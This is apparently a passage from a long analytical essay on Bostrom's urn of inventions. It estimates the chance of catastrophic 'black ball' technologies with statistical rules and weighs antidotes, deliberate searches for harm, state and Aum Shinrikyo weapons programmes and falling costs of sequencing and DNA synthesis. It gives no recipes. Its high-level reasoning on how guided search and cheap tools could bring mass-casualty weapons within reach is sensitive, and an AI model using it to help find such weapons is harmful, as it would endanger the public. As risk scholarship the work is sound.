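The limit looks much tighter if every small invention counts as a draw. Patent offices have issued at least 100 million patents, and one academic database lists 120 million papers. Bostrom's definition of technology also includes procedures, institutions and ideas, so the total could plausibly be 500 million draws. One critic of his hypothesis has used this total to suggest that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones.

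The record doesn't rule out a somewhat higher share, since the 3/n rule gives a 95 per cent upper limit of one in 167 million. That is a tiny risk per invention, but it is compatible with Harling's highest figure. If inventions keep pace with output, the next century will bring about 4.8 billion of them. A share of one in 500 million would then mean nine or ten black balls on average.

Even the limit per invention is tighter than the evidence justifies, because it treats the draws as independent. Thousands of toothbrush patents test much the same possibility. Suppose that the 500 million inventions fall into 10,000 families, and that the members of each family are either all safe or all dangerous. Then there have been only 10,000 independent draws, and the limit is 3 in 10,000 per family. This makes little difference to a forecast for the next century if the number of families grows in proportion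 to the number of inventions, because the forecast depends on the ratio of future draws to past ones.

Many families are also irrelevant, because an invention such as a new toothbrush or accounting rule has no obvious way to amplify a small input into worldwide harm. If only one invention in a million could conceivably do so, the record contains 500 relevant draws, and the limit for the next such invention is 0.6 per cent. Nobody knows the true number of relevant draws, but it is surely far below 500 million.

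### What the prior contributes

Laplace's prior gives a 50 per cent chance that more than half of all inventions are black balls, which is hard to believe even before looking at the record. In a comment on Harling's post, the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that Laplace's rule tends to overestimate probabilities. It implies that anything will happen eventually, whereas he would allow some chance that the urn has no black balls.

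Another prior gives equal weight to each factor of ten, so a share between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand is as likely as one between one in a million and one in ten million. For an event that has never happened, this prior gives an answer only if the analyst also sets a minimum possible share. The table applies several priors to Harling's count of output, with the same past and future draws each time.

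| Prior | Chance of a black ball in the next century |
|---|---|
| Every share equally likely (Laplace) | 90 per cent |
| Every factor of ten equally likely, down to one in a trillion | 20 per cent |
| Every factor of ten equally likely, down to one in 10²⁰ | 8 per cent |
| A 10 per cent chance of no black balls, otherwise Laplace | 2 in a million |

The last figure is no more trustworthy than the first. Under Laplace's prior, the chance of drawing 3.9 million balls without a black one was only about one in 3.9 million. The record therefore nearly rules out that prior, and "no black balls" is favoured because it is the only alternative considered. The last figure also depends on the unit. If a draw is $1 trillion of output instead of $1 billion, the figure rises a thousandfold, to 0.2 per cent.

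The two middle rows are more sensible, but they depend on the smallest share allowed, and the record provides almost no evidence about that. Sevilla and Erdil avoid the problem by adding one imaginary occurrence to the data, which they acknowledge makes low rates artificially unlikely. They recommend using any available background knowledge to choose a better prior.

### Gaps in the record

Sempere's other objection was that survivors would underestimate the risk of extinction. Harling replied that Bostrom's black balls need not cause extinction. At Bostrom's threshold, 85 per cent of people would survive to notice the disaster, and even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow would correct their estimate of the risk by a factor of at most 1/0.85, or about 1.2. If a technology killed 90 per cent of people, the correction could be as large as ten.

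It is also unclear whether every past draw was white. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, have argued that the risk was always very low. Nuclear weapons are not easy to build, but counting them as one black ball in 250 draws would raise the chance of another in the next century from 28 to 49 per cent.

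Recent inventions have had little time to do harm. Based on Harling's figures, about a quarter of all output since 1750 came in the latest decade of his data. If a dangerous discovery takes ten years or more to become cheap enough for a small group to use, that quarter of the record is not yet evidence of safety.

A bigger problem is that black balls might lie further down the urn, as Harling put it, because later inventions are more powerful. If no invention before 1950 could have let a small group wreck civilisation, there were only about 70 relevant yearly draws when Harling was writing, and the chance of drawing a black ball in the next century becomes 100/171, or 58 per cent. If the dangerous region began in 2010, the chance is 90 per cent. If people haven't reached it yet, there are no relevant draws and the formula gives 99 per cent, a figure that comes entirely from Laplace's prior.

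If dangerous technologies do tend to be discovered late, the absence of cheap catastrophic ones so far supports neither reassurance nor a high estimate of how many remain. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem" in *Dark Speculation*, which is about catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

### Whether the urn can be mapped

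Ćirković thinks it is a mistake to treat invention as a lottery. Engineers develop, test and improve a technology in steps they can explain, usually in terms of technologies they already have. He therefore thinks his proposed map of technologies is feasible and that people could use it to leave the black balls in the urn. He compares the task to repairing a car. A driver who knows nothing about its tens of thousands of parts might despair, but a good mechanic needs only a rough idea of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail.

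The history of the atomic bomb partly supports Ćirković. H. G. Wells described nuclear warfare in a 1914 novel, and Ćirković points out that the book influenced Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction 19 years later. So someone had identified the right area of technology well in advance. But Wells could not have known the most important fact, which was whether a bomb would need a vast industry or just a battery and two sheets of glass.

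Ćirković considers the objection that the space of technologies may be too complex to map, and answers it with a list of confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars were made of, and Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. These examples show that experts are too quick to call things impossible, but they also show that experts are bad at judging what is technically possible, a skill that mapping the space would require. Ćirković concedes that past surprises don't prove the problem solvable, though he puts the burden of proof on the sceptics.

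Another weakness of the comparison with a mechanic is that mechanics learn which parts fail by seeing many broken cars, but nobody has seen a civilisation destroyed by an easy catastrophic technology. For the easiest technologies, identifying the danger precisely might also amount to discovering the technology. In the "easy nukes" scenario, anyone who knew exactly what the dangerous technology was would already know how to build the bomb.

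Still, Ćirković is right that dependence among technologies undermines the statistics. Laplace's rule assumes that the order of the draws doesn't matter. With dependence, a harmless record in metallurgy may not be evidence about synthetic biology, and one dangerous discovery may make several related ones much more likely. A partial map of how technologies are related could help by showing which past inventions resemble a proposed one, even if it couldn't identify every catastrophic technology.

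### Antidotes

Another objection to the simple urn is that later inventions can neutralise earlier ones. Cheap vaccines and better masks, for example, could make an engineered virus much less dangerous. The critic who suggested the one-in-500-million ratio argues that with so many white balls, there is probably an antidote among them for every black ball. If so, faster research in every field would be safer, because the antidotes would arrive sooner.

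The argument has some force when a dangerous technology would take a while to cause a disaster. Suppose researchers find a defence 20 years after they discover the technology, deploying the defence takes another five years, and each year until then carries a 10 per cent chance of devastation. The chance of avoiding devastation for all 25 years is 7 per cent. If research goes ten times faster and deployment still takes five years, the wait falls to seven years and the chance rises to 48 per cent.

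Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high, because technological development speeds up solutions and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. But the 2024 version of their paper includes a case where the danger grows with technology while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. In that case, civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely if technology grows slowly enough, but above a threshold rate, catastrophe is eventually certain.

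The large number of beneficial inventions is weak evidence that an antidote exists for each catastrophic one, since most inventions have nothing to do with any particular danger. Bostrom thinks there may never be a technology that protects cities against nuclear weapons. Even if an antidote exists, it may have to reach billions of people to protect them from a weapon that needs to work only once.

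Developing an antidote quickly helps little if disaster soon follows the discovery of a dangerous technology. With a 90 per cent chance of devastation each year, the chance of surviving even a seven-year wait is one in ten million, so the antidote would have to be in place before the danger appeared. If the order of discovery were random, the antidote to a given black ball would come first half the time. For ten unrelated black balls, each with its own antidote, the chance that all ten antidotes came first would be 1 in 1,024. Bostrom therefore wants researchers and funders to develop protective technologies sooner and dangerous ones later.

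## Searching for harm on purpose

Almost none of the inventors in that record were trying to wreck civilisation, and the natural record comes from processes with no such goal. Someone deliberately looking for an easy catastrophic technology might find one that hasn't arisen by chance in billions of years.

A common example is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963). It is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine. At the end of the book, a piece falls into the sea and nearly all life on Earth dies (Slate, 2013). Freezing the sea this way takes almost no energy from whoever drops the piece, because the water molecules only rearrange.

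*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) argues that the oceans' not having frozen is weak evidence about whether somebody could design a seed crystal for ice-nine. The usual argument against ice-nine is that water molecules constantly form new arrangements, so if it were possible, the oceans would have frozen long ago. Nielsen accepts that this makes ice-nine unlikely to form by chance in the next thousand years. But chance would almost certainly have missed a seed that was even moderately complicated.

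A rough calculation supports him. The oceans hold about 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules. If each shifted position a trillion times a second for four billion years, they would have made about 6 × 10⁷⁵ moves. Suppose each molecule in a seed could sit in ten ways and only one combination works. A seed of 50 molecules would then have 10⁵⁰ arrangements, and the right one would have formed many times. A seed of 100 molecules would have 10¹⁰⁰ arrangements, and the chance that the right one had ever formed would be less than one in 10²⁴.

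But molecules settle into stable patterns more often than they would by chance, and crystals can grow from small ordered clusters, which is why ordinary ice forms so easily. Counting arrangements therefore exaggerates how easily a stable seed could go undiscovered, so the usual reply is stronger for water than the calculation implies. Nielsen himself doesn't think ice-nine is likely.

### Polywater and vanishing crystals

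In the 1960s some scientists thought they had made something like ice-nine. Soviet chemists reported that water vapour condensed in very fine glass tubes into a dense, stable liquid, called polywater. According to Time, the physicist Frank Donahoe feared that it would feed on natural water and turn the Earth into a "reasonable facsimile of Venus", while the chemist Ellis Lippincott considered the danger slight. Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* quotes a 1969 letter to *Nature* that urged scientists to "treat it as the most deadly virus until its safety is established". Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities.

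The recipe for polywater was simple, and water vapour has been condensing in fine cracks in quartz for billions of years, so the usual reply to ice-nine was a good reply to polywater. The natural record is more reassuring when a recipe is closer to something that happens anyway.

Other substances do sometimes behave like ice-nine. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015) reviews cases in which chemists could no longer make a crystal they had made before. Usually a more stable form has appeared, and stray specks of it seed each new batch. *Comprehensive Investigation of Polymorphic Stability and Phase Transformation Kinetics in Tegoprazan* lists the HIV drug ritonavir among several that companies have recalled over such changes. Its maker had produced some 240 batches of capsules before a less soluble form turned up in 1998 and spread through the plant within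 weeks. After 240 good batches, the 3/n rule would have put the risk for the next one at no more than 1.25 per cent.

*Polymorph Screening and Investigation of Charge Transport of ditBuC6-BTBT* describes the same thing in a semiconductor. Crystals of the first form had lasted for several months without changing. Once a second form appeared in the laboratory, stray seed crystals converted the first form within days, and a year later the original recipe produced only the second form.

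These takeovers stop when the substance runs out, and the world's supply of ritonavir is small. But they show that people can handle a substance for years without encountering its most stable form. The argument that "it would have happened by now" is stronger for water, which has been around far longer than any drug, but it carries almost no weight for a newly invented material.

Proteins allow a better estimate of how many possibilities evolution has tested. *Percolation in protein sequence space* puts the number of different proteins at up to 10⁴³ over four billion years of evolution, out of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences for a medium-sized protein. In *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, Dryden, Thomson and White (2008) think that comparison is misleading, because many amino acids can substitute for one another. They find it plausible that life has already explored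 all the sequences that matter for function.

Whether evolution could have tried every possible protein depends heavily on the protein's length. If only two classes of amino acid mattered, evolution could have tried all 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, distinct versions of a protein with 100 amino acids, but only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁹⁰ versions of one with 300. So Dryden and colleagues may be right about small proteins, but their argument is less reassuring about large ones, and even less so about organisms with thousands of proteins.

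### Fifteen steps

Nielsen argues that new weapons usually come from better understanding, because people then know where to look. A made-up example shows how much difference knowing where to look can make.

Suppose one design in 10²⁰ is dangerous. After 10¹⁵ random trials, the expected number of dangerous finds is 0.00001, so the chance that every trial was harmless is 99.999 per cent. If they were all harmless, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 10¹⁵ per trial. That limit is correct, since the true rate is 300,000 times smaller.

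Suppose that a searcher knows enough to discard nine tenths of the remaining harmless designs at each of 15 steps, while keeping all the dangerous ones. This leaves one in every 10¹⁵ harmless designs. The dangerous share has risen to about one in 100,000, so the searcher can expect to find a dangerous design after about 100,000 trials. The chance per trial is now three billion times higher than the limit from the random record, which applied only to draws from the whole collection.

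Real searchers make mistakes, so some of their cuts will remove the dangerous designs they are looking for. The table shows how this affects the search if there are many such designs to begin with.

| Dangerous designs kept at each step | Dangerous designs left after 15 steps | Average number of trials for a hit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 per cent | 100,000 |
| 90 per cent | 21 per cent | 490,000 |
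| 50 per cent | 0.003 per cent | 3.3 billion |
| 10 per cent, no better than chance | One in 10¹⁵ | 10²⁰ |

A searcher with fairly good judgement does almost as well as a perfect one. A searcher whose judgement is right half the time needs billions of trials, which might be possible on a computer but not in a laboratory. A searcher with no understanding gains nothing from the 15 steps.

Knowing that something is possible is valuable in itself because it narrows the search. Before August 1945, a government considering an atomic bomb had to allow for the chance that no design would work. After Hiroshima, every government knew that at least one did. With a lot of help from spies, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

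### Whether anyone can rehearse a catastrophe

The main objection to this argument is that each cut needs feedback. Imagine a lock with 20 dials of ten digits each, which has 10²⁰ combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, anyone can open the lock in at most 200 tries. If nothing happens until all 20 digits are right, a determined thief does no better than someone turning the dials idly. Nobody can practise wrecking civilisation, so somebody looking for a way to do it may get no sign that they are getting closer.

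How much protection this gives depends on whether small tests can predict large effects. For nuclear weapons they could, because physicists can measure how close a chain reaction is to the threshold while R is still below one. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite in layers, counted neutrons as the pile grew, and predicted almost exactly which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. The designers of the uranium bomb trusted their small-scale measurements so much that they never tested a complete bomb before one was dropped on Hiroshima.

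Ice-nine would be easy to test too, because a seed that converted a drop of water would convert an ocean, but a successful test could itself cause a catastrophe. The difficulty would be in designing the seed. A crystal that was nearly ice-nine would do nothing unusual to a glass of water, so researchers would need theory to tell whether a design was getting closer. As far as Nielsen knew in 2023, physicists could not yet derive even the ordinary flow of water from the equations that govern its molecules.

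Small tests are much less informative when the harm depends on how a whole society responds. An epidemic's R depends on immunity, travel and what people do once they hear about the disease, none of which are present in a laboratory. A test on a few computers likewise gives little idea of how a failure would spread through a national power grid. Tests of poisons are in between, because animal experiments can show roughly how much of a poison is lethal but not how many people a given quantity would reach.

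Nielsen makes a similar distinction when he asks which discoveries people, or very capable machines, could make by thought alone. Thought can achieve a lot where a theory is accurate and already includes the relevant facts. His example is public-key cryptography, which mathematicians discovered without a laboratory and which lets strangers exchange secret messages. In fields such as medicine and climate science, where the answer depends on accidents of history, people have to make observations, because even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal facts such as the human body's use of DNA.

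So the objection is strong for epidemics and social collapse, and weak for hazards that follow from well-understood physics. In the worked example, if tests could guide only ten of the 15 steps, the dangerous share would be one in ten billion instead of one in 100,000, and almost no laboratory could succeed.

Someone searching for a catastrophic weapon could succeed without a full-scale test in two ways. The first is to learn from catastrophes that have already happened. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, so nobody needs an experiment to learn that it spreads. Such evidence helps only with hazards similar to known ones. The second is luck, since a searcher who can't predict a weapon's effect may underestimate it. Thomas Midgley had no feedback about the ozone layer when he developed CFCs, but they still damaged it.

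### What governments found

States have searched for better weapons for generations, with budgets that no small group could match. By one widely cited estimate, the United States spent about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars on nuclear weapons and related programmes between 1940 and 1996. Results came quickly at first, and the bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 was about 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima nine years earlier.

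Much larger weapons seemed feasible. In 1954 Edward Teller proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb, 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested. The proposal shocked others at the meeting, and nobody built the bomb. In 1950 Leo Szilard warned that a few hydrogen bombs containing cobalt could make the world uninhabitable. Nielsen doubts they would be as destructive as Szilard expected, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has built them either.

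The search for a bomb that uses fusion alone is more relevant here. Such a bomb would need no uranium or plutonium, which would remove the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy has disclosed that it invested substantially in this idea and that no credible design resulted. This is probably the best direct evidence against "easy nukes", because capable people with a large budget and extensive relevant theory looked for something similar and failed. It doesn't show that such a weapon is impossible. Even a successful design might have needed the resources of a state.

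Work on chemical weapons has a longer history but has achieved less. In the First World War, armies used about 124,000 tonnes of chemical agents, which killed about 90,000 soldiers, or one for every 1.4 tonnes. Later agents were far more toxic, and by the time the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, governments held more than 70,000 tonnes. But poisons don't multiply after release, so even if they killed 1,000 times as many people per tonne as they did in the war, reaching Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths would take more than 1.6 million tonnes.

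The Soviet Union made by far the largest effort to develop biological weapons, which can amplify themselves. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* dates the programme from the 1920s to at least the 1990s, with a massive expansion as Moscow was signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* puts the staff of the main civilian organisation, Biopreparat, at about 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. Another 15,000 people worked at military institutes, and about 10,000 scientists worked on weapons against crops and livestock.

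Experts disagree about what all these people achieved. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* credits the programme with genetically altered, antibiotic-resistant pathogens and sophisticated delivery systems, far beyond anything known elsewhere. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), concludes that the Soviet Union turned several long-known diseases into weapons, but that its work on engineered pathogens never got past the exploratory stage. The table gives her figures for five programmes.

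| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Several known agents in a variety of weapons |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal based on about six agents |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
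| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

The two accounts of the Soviet programme conflict less than they seem to. A programme can be far ahead of all others and still be a poor return on $35 billion, and a microbe altered in a laboratory needs much more development to become a reliable weapon.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the results were disappointing because living organisms behave unpredictably, so the work depends on skills that people learn through practice and from one another, and can't fully write down. Secrecy makes these skills harder to pass on because it keeps specialists apart. On this view, most of the difficulty lies in skill and organisation, and a published paper reveals much less than people fear. Whether new tools will replace those skills, and how quickly the technology will become easier to use, is a separate question.

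### Aum Shinrikyo

The governments in the table wanted to survive their own weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in 1987, is the best-documented group that came to want an apocalypse. By the mid-1990s it had recruited more than 10,000 people, some with scientific training. According to Nielsen, its leaders first predicted a nuclear war that only a chosen few would survive. After the cult failed to win political power in 1990, they began trying to cause the apocalypse themselves. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium.

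On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend as saying that police later found enough sarin to kill more than four million people. Such estimates divide the stock by the lethal dose, which assumes that every dose reaches a different person. The gap between that estimate and the 13 deaths shows that toxicity is a poor predictor of the harm a small group can do with a substance.

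The biological programme did worse. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that it failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation, and that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than people often claim. He partly blames the cult itself, because a paranoid and sometimes violent organisation hinders sound scientific judgement. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, used accounts from key insiders to study the difficulties the cult had in making chemical and biological weapons.

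If Rosenau is right, the people who most want to destroy civilisation may tend to be bad at the patient work it would take. That would reduce the danger from any technology that needs long development, but would matter much less for one that was easy to use. The argument also rests heavily on one cult, Aum Shinrikyo, and Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failure did not dissuade the group.

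Aum was also trying to use weapons that states had already developed. Its failure is evidence that the cost of using them was still too high for a group with about $10 million to spend, but it provides almost no evidence about what a search for new weapons would have found.

### How far this record goes

Bleek knows of only two attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread biological weapons through the air. One was the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001, which killed five people. Neither attempt caused mass casualties, but with only two trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance that an attempt causes them is 78 per cent. If historians could identify 30 serious state programmes of all kinds, and none had found an easy catastrophic technology, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 10 per cent per programme. That limit would be too low, because the programmes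 were not independent. They used much the same science and stole from one another.

The record is better evidence about particular targets than about programmes in general. Well-funded specialists looked hard for more powerful bombs, deadlier poisons and more useful pathogens. As far as is known, they found nothing with the science of their day that would let a small group devastate civilisation cheaply. The failure of tens of thousands of people to find such a weapon is evidence that it was not easy to find by those routes in 1980.

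The superpowers' weapons programs may have missed an easily made bomb because they weren't looking for one. A government wants a weapon that it can control and that its enemies can't easily copy. A bomb that anybody could make would have been a disaster for both superpowers, so neither had much reason to fund a search for one, except perhaps to learn what to guard against.

If a weapons scientist found a cheap way to cause a catastrophe, the public might never hear of it. Ted Taylor said he was keeping one way of making a bomb to himself because it was so simple. Nielsen points out that the most convincing argument for such a danger would be a detailed recipe, which nobody should publish. The lack of public examples is therefore weaker evidence that none exist than it would be in most fields, though a secret known to thousands of people for decades would probably have leaked.

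The record of past searches also becomes outdated quickly. In 1935, after centuries of paying for better explosives, governments could not have built a nuclear weapon at any price, but by 1945 the United States had used two. The Soviet biological weapons programme was at its largest before anyone had sequenced the complete genome of a bacterium, so its failures are weak evidence about what a similar effort could do now.

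People have made some dangerous discoveries while pursuing other goals. A German chemist looking for insecticides in the 1930s discovered the first nerve agents. Decades later, as Nielsen mentions, researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. These scientists had training, funding and feedback at every step, and no reason to hide their work, advantages that Aum never had.

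## Whether the cheap discoveries have already been made

In 1897 J. J. Thomson identified the electron with glass tubes that fitted on a laboratory bench. Finding the Higgs boson in 2012 took the Large Hadron Collider and two teams of about 3,000 physicists each. Economists compare a field whose easy discoveries have already been made to a fished-out pond. If researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, any catastrophic technology still unknown is probably hard to find, and a group like Aum Shinrikyo could not afford the search.

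Progress seems to have become more expensive, at least in some fields. But a small group can use a discovery it didn't make, and several important technologies became far cheaper to use after others had paid to discover them.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence comes from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They started from a simple equation:

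growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, the average researcher must be contributing less. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which allows for differences in skill.

Computer chips are the clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pace known as Moore's law, but sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 per cent a year. The number of transistors doubled some 21 times over the period, so each doubling needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

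Other fields look similar. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them rose six- to 24-fold. Across the American economy, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues calculated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

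Progress can continue even as each researcher becomes less productive. If there are 18 times as many researchers and each is an eighteenth as productive, chips improve as fast as before. In terms of the urn, people may be drawing balls as quickly as ever but using more research effort to draw each one.

### What counts as an idea

The result for chips depends on how one defines an idea, as Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, each researcher would have become about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster by the end of that period. The critics also point out that Bloom and colleagues used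 a different definition for medicine, counting years of life saved rather than percentage growth.

Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim is about exponential growth. They asked whether anyone believed that as many researchers were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. That is a good defence of their claim about growth, but an easy catastrophic technology might need only one discovery, whether or not that discovery raised anyone's productivity.

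Patents are closer to a count of separate discoveries. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) matched American patents to census records of firms from 1977 to 2021. It found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending had risen. "Breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, had also risen per dollar. According to Asterisk, breakthroughs per dollar have risen threefold since 1977.

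Fort and colleagues also looked at what happened when a particular firm spent more. At the start of the period, a firm that doubled its research spending typically got about 20 per cent more patents. By 2016 it got about 39 per cent more. Extra money still brought less than a proportional return, but the return had improved. (These are correlations, so the spending may not have caused all the extra patents.)

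Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing had roughly doubled since the 1970s. They think rivals now make one another's innovations obsolete sooner, which could explain how research became more effective while overall productivity growth stagnated.

Other measures suggest the opposite. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists a 2017 analysis of 2.9 million American patents, in which Funk and Owen-Smith found that newer patents tended to be less "destabilizing" to earlier technology than those of the late 1970s. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity and notes that they don't rise and fall together.

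There is strong evidence that improving chips and crops at a constant percentage rate takes more and more work, but much weaker evidence that new ideas in general are running out. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. The ideas that matter here are especially likely to be missing, because a company has little reason to patent a cheap way to wreck civilisation.

### Costly to find, cheap to use

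Even if every remaining discovery cost a billion dollars to make, a small group might still be able to afford to use what was discovered. Sequencing the first human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. A draft of another genome cost about $14 million by 2006 and less than $1,500 by late 2015. Illumina (2025), which makes sequencing machines, puts the price at around $200. In February 2026 a competitor announced a machine that would sequence a genome for $100, according to a newspaper report quoted by Human Progress (2026).

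Those figures are for different products. The first team had to map the genome and piece it together from scratch, whereas later laboratories can compare their results with the finished sequence. So sequencing is cheap today partly because somebody already paid for the first genome. The NHGRI figures also leave out most of the work of interpreting the data, which a user still has to do or pay for.

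The price of making DNA has fallen too, though less steadily. The biotechnology analyst Robert Carlson (2022) found that a synthetic gene cost $25 per base, or letter of DNA, in 1999 and 2 cents in 2017. But BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) lists prices of 7 to 15 cents from four suppliers' websites. The two sources may not cover the same services, so the higher figures don't prove that prices have risen, but they are consistent with the finding in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2025) that American gene-synthesis services had "improved only modestly" in six years.

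Carlson had warned that DNA prices might not keep falling. Suppliers often sold DNA for less than it cost to make, and many went bankrupt. Demand is also limited because a customer who has settled on a design needs only one copy, which cells can then multiply. Because one copy is enough, stalled prices offer little protection against anything that copies itself.

Cheap DNA doesn't make every biological technology easy to use, because the skill required is a bigger obstacle than the price of DNA. Even the most thoroughly studied microbes depend on more than 70 genes whose functions nobody understands, according to the Stanford review, so engineers who alter cells still work largely by trial and error.

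Computing is the most familiar example. Carlson's data show 2,250 transistors on a chip in 1971 and 592 million in 2004. The number of transistors rose far more than the price of a chip, so the price per transistor fell sharply. Bloom and colleagues found that each improvement took more researchers over the same decades. The table compares the three technologies, with sequencing figures from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a summary of the NHGRI data.

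| Technology | Early figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a human genome | $95 million (2001) | About $500 (2022) | 190,000 times cheaper |
| Making a synthetic gene, per base | $25 (1999) | About 11 cents (2026) | About 230 times cheaper |
| Transistors on a chip | 2,250 (1971) | 592 million (2004) | 263,000 times as many |

Fissile material has stayed out of reach for small groups. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that older gaseous diffusion plants needed, but a centrifuge plant is still a large industrial project. Governments also restrict the equipment, and international inspectors track much of the material. More than 80 years after the Trinity test, nine countries have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no small group does.

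Demand explains part of the difference. Millions of people buy computers, and thousands of laboratories sequence DNA, so companies compete to lower the prices of both and will sell to almost anyone. An advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion, but people who want a phone don't have to build one. Highly enriched uranium has few lawful buyers, and they don't compare sellers' prices. A catastrophic technology would be hardest to keep from small groups if its ingredients were things the public already wanted, like the metal and glass in Bostrom's "easy nukes".

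These examples show that a high discovery cost is poor evidence of a high cost of use. They can't show how often the cost of using a technology falls, because they are famous successes, and nobody keeps price records for technologies that stayed expensive and disappeared.

### New fields and new combinations

Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s. According to ZME Science, this suggests that ideas in a field may become easier to find before they become harder to find.

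People also move on to new fields. Guzey and colleagues point out that economists doing the same study a century or two ago would have had to measure progress in gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and would have learned nothing about transistors. Bloom and colleagues considered this objection, but their answer relies on the slowdown in the whole economy, which Fort and colleagues attribute to something other than a shortage of ideas.

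Patent records show that the search for new technologies can shift substantially between industries. Fort and colleagues found that manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 per cent to 12 per cent over the period they examined. By the 2010s, firms in information, management and professional services held 66 per cent, so a study of manufacturers alone would have missed most of the breakthroughs.

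A new instrument can make first discoveries cheap again. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper, discovered bacteria in the 1670s with lenses he had made himself. Earlier scholars without a good enough microscope could not have done so at any price. Cheap sequencing may be having a similar effect in biology. According to Illumina, scientists who had written doctoral dissertations on a single gene found that they could read an entire genome in days. The online essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* describes the general pattern as a balance in which ideas get harder to find while people get better at finding them. Its author thinks the second effect has usually been stronger over the long run.

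Some easy discoveries go unmade for a long time. People had been using graphite for centuries when, in 2004, Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov reported isolating graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by peeling flakes off graphite with sticky tape. They needed a well-equipped laboratory to show what they had made, but almost anyone can repeat the peeling. More recently, AI systems have found short results in heavily studied fields.

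There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that ideas will run out. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones. Suppose researchers know 1,000 ideas and can test 10,000 pairs a year. Testing all 499,500 pairs would take them 50 years. But if the first year's tests produce 100 new ideas, those create another 105,000 pairs, ten times as many as the researchers have just tested. Testing every combination of three from the original 1,000 ideas would take over 16,000 years at the same rate. Weitzman concluded that growth is limited mainly by people's ability to turn abundant potential ideas into something usable.

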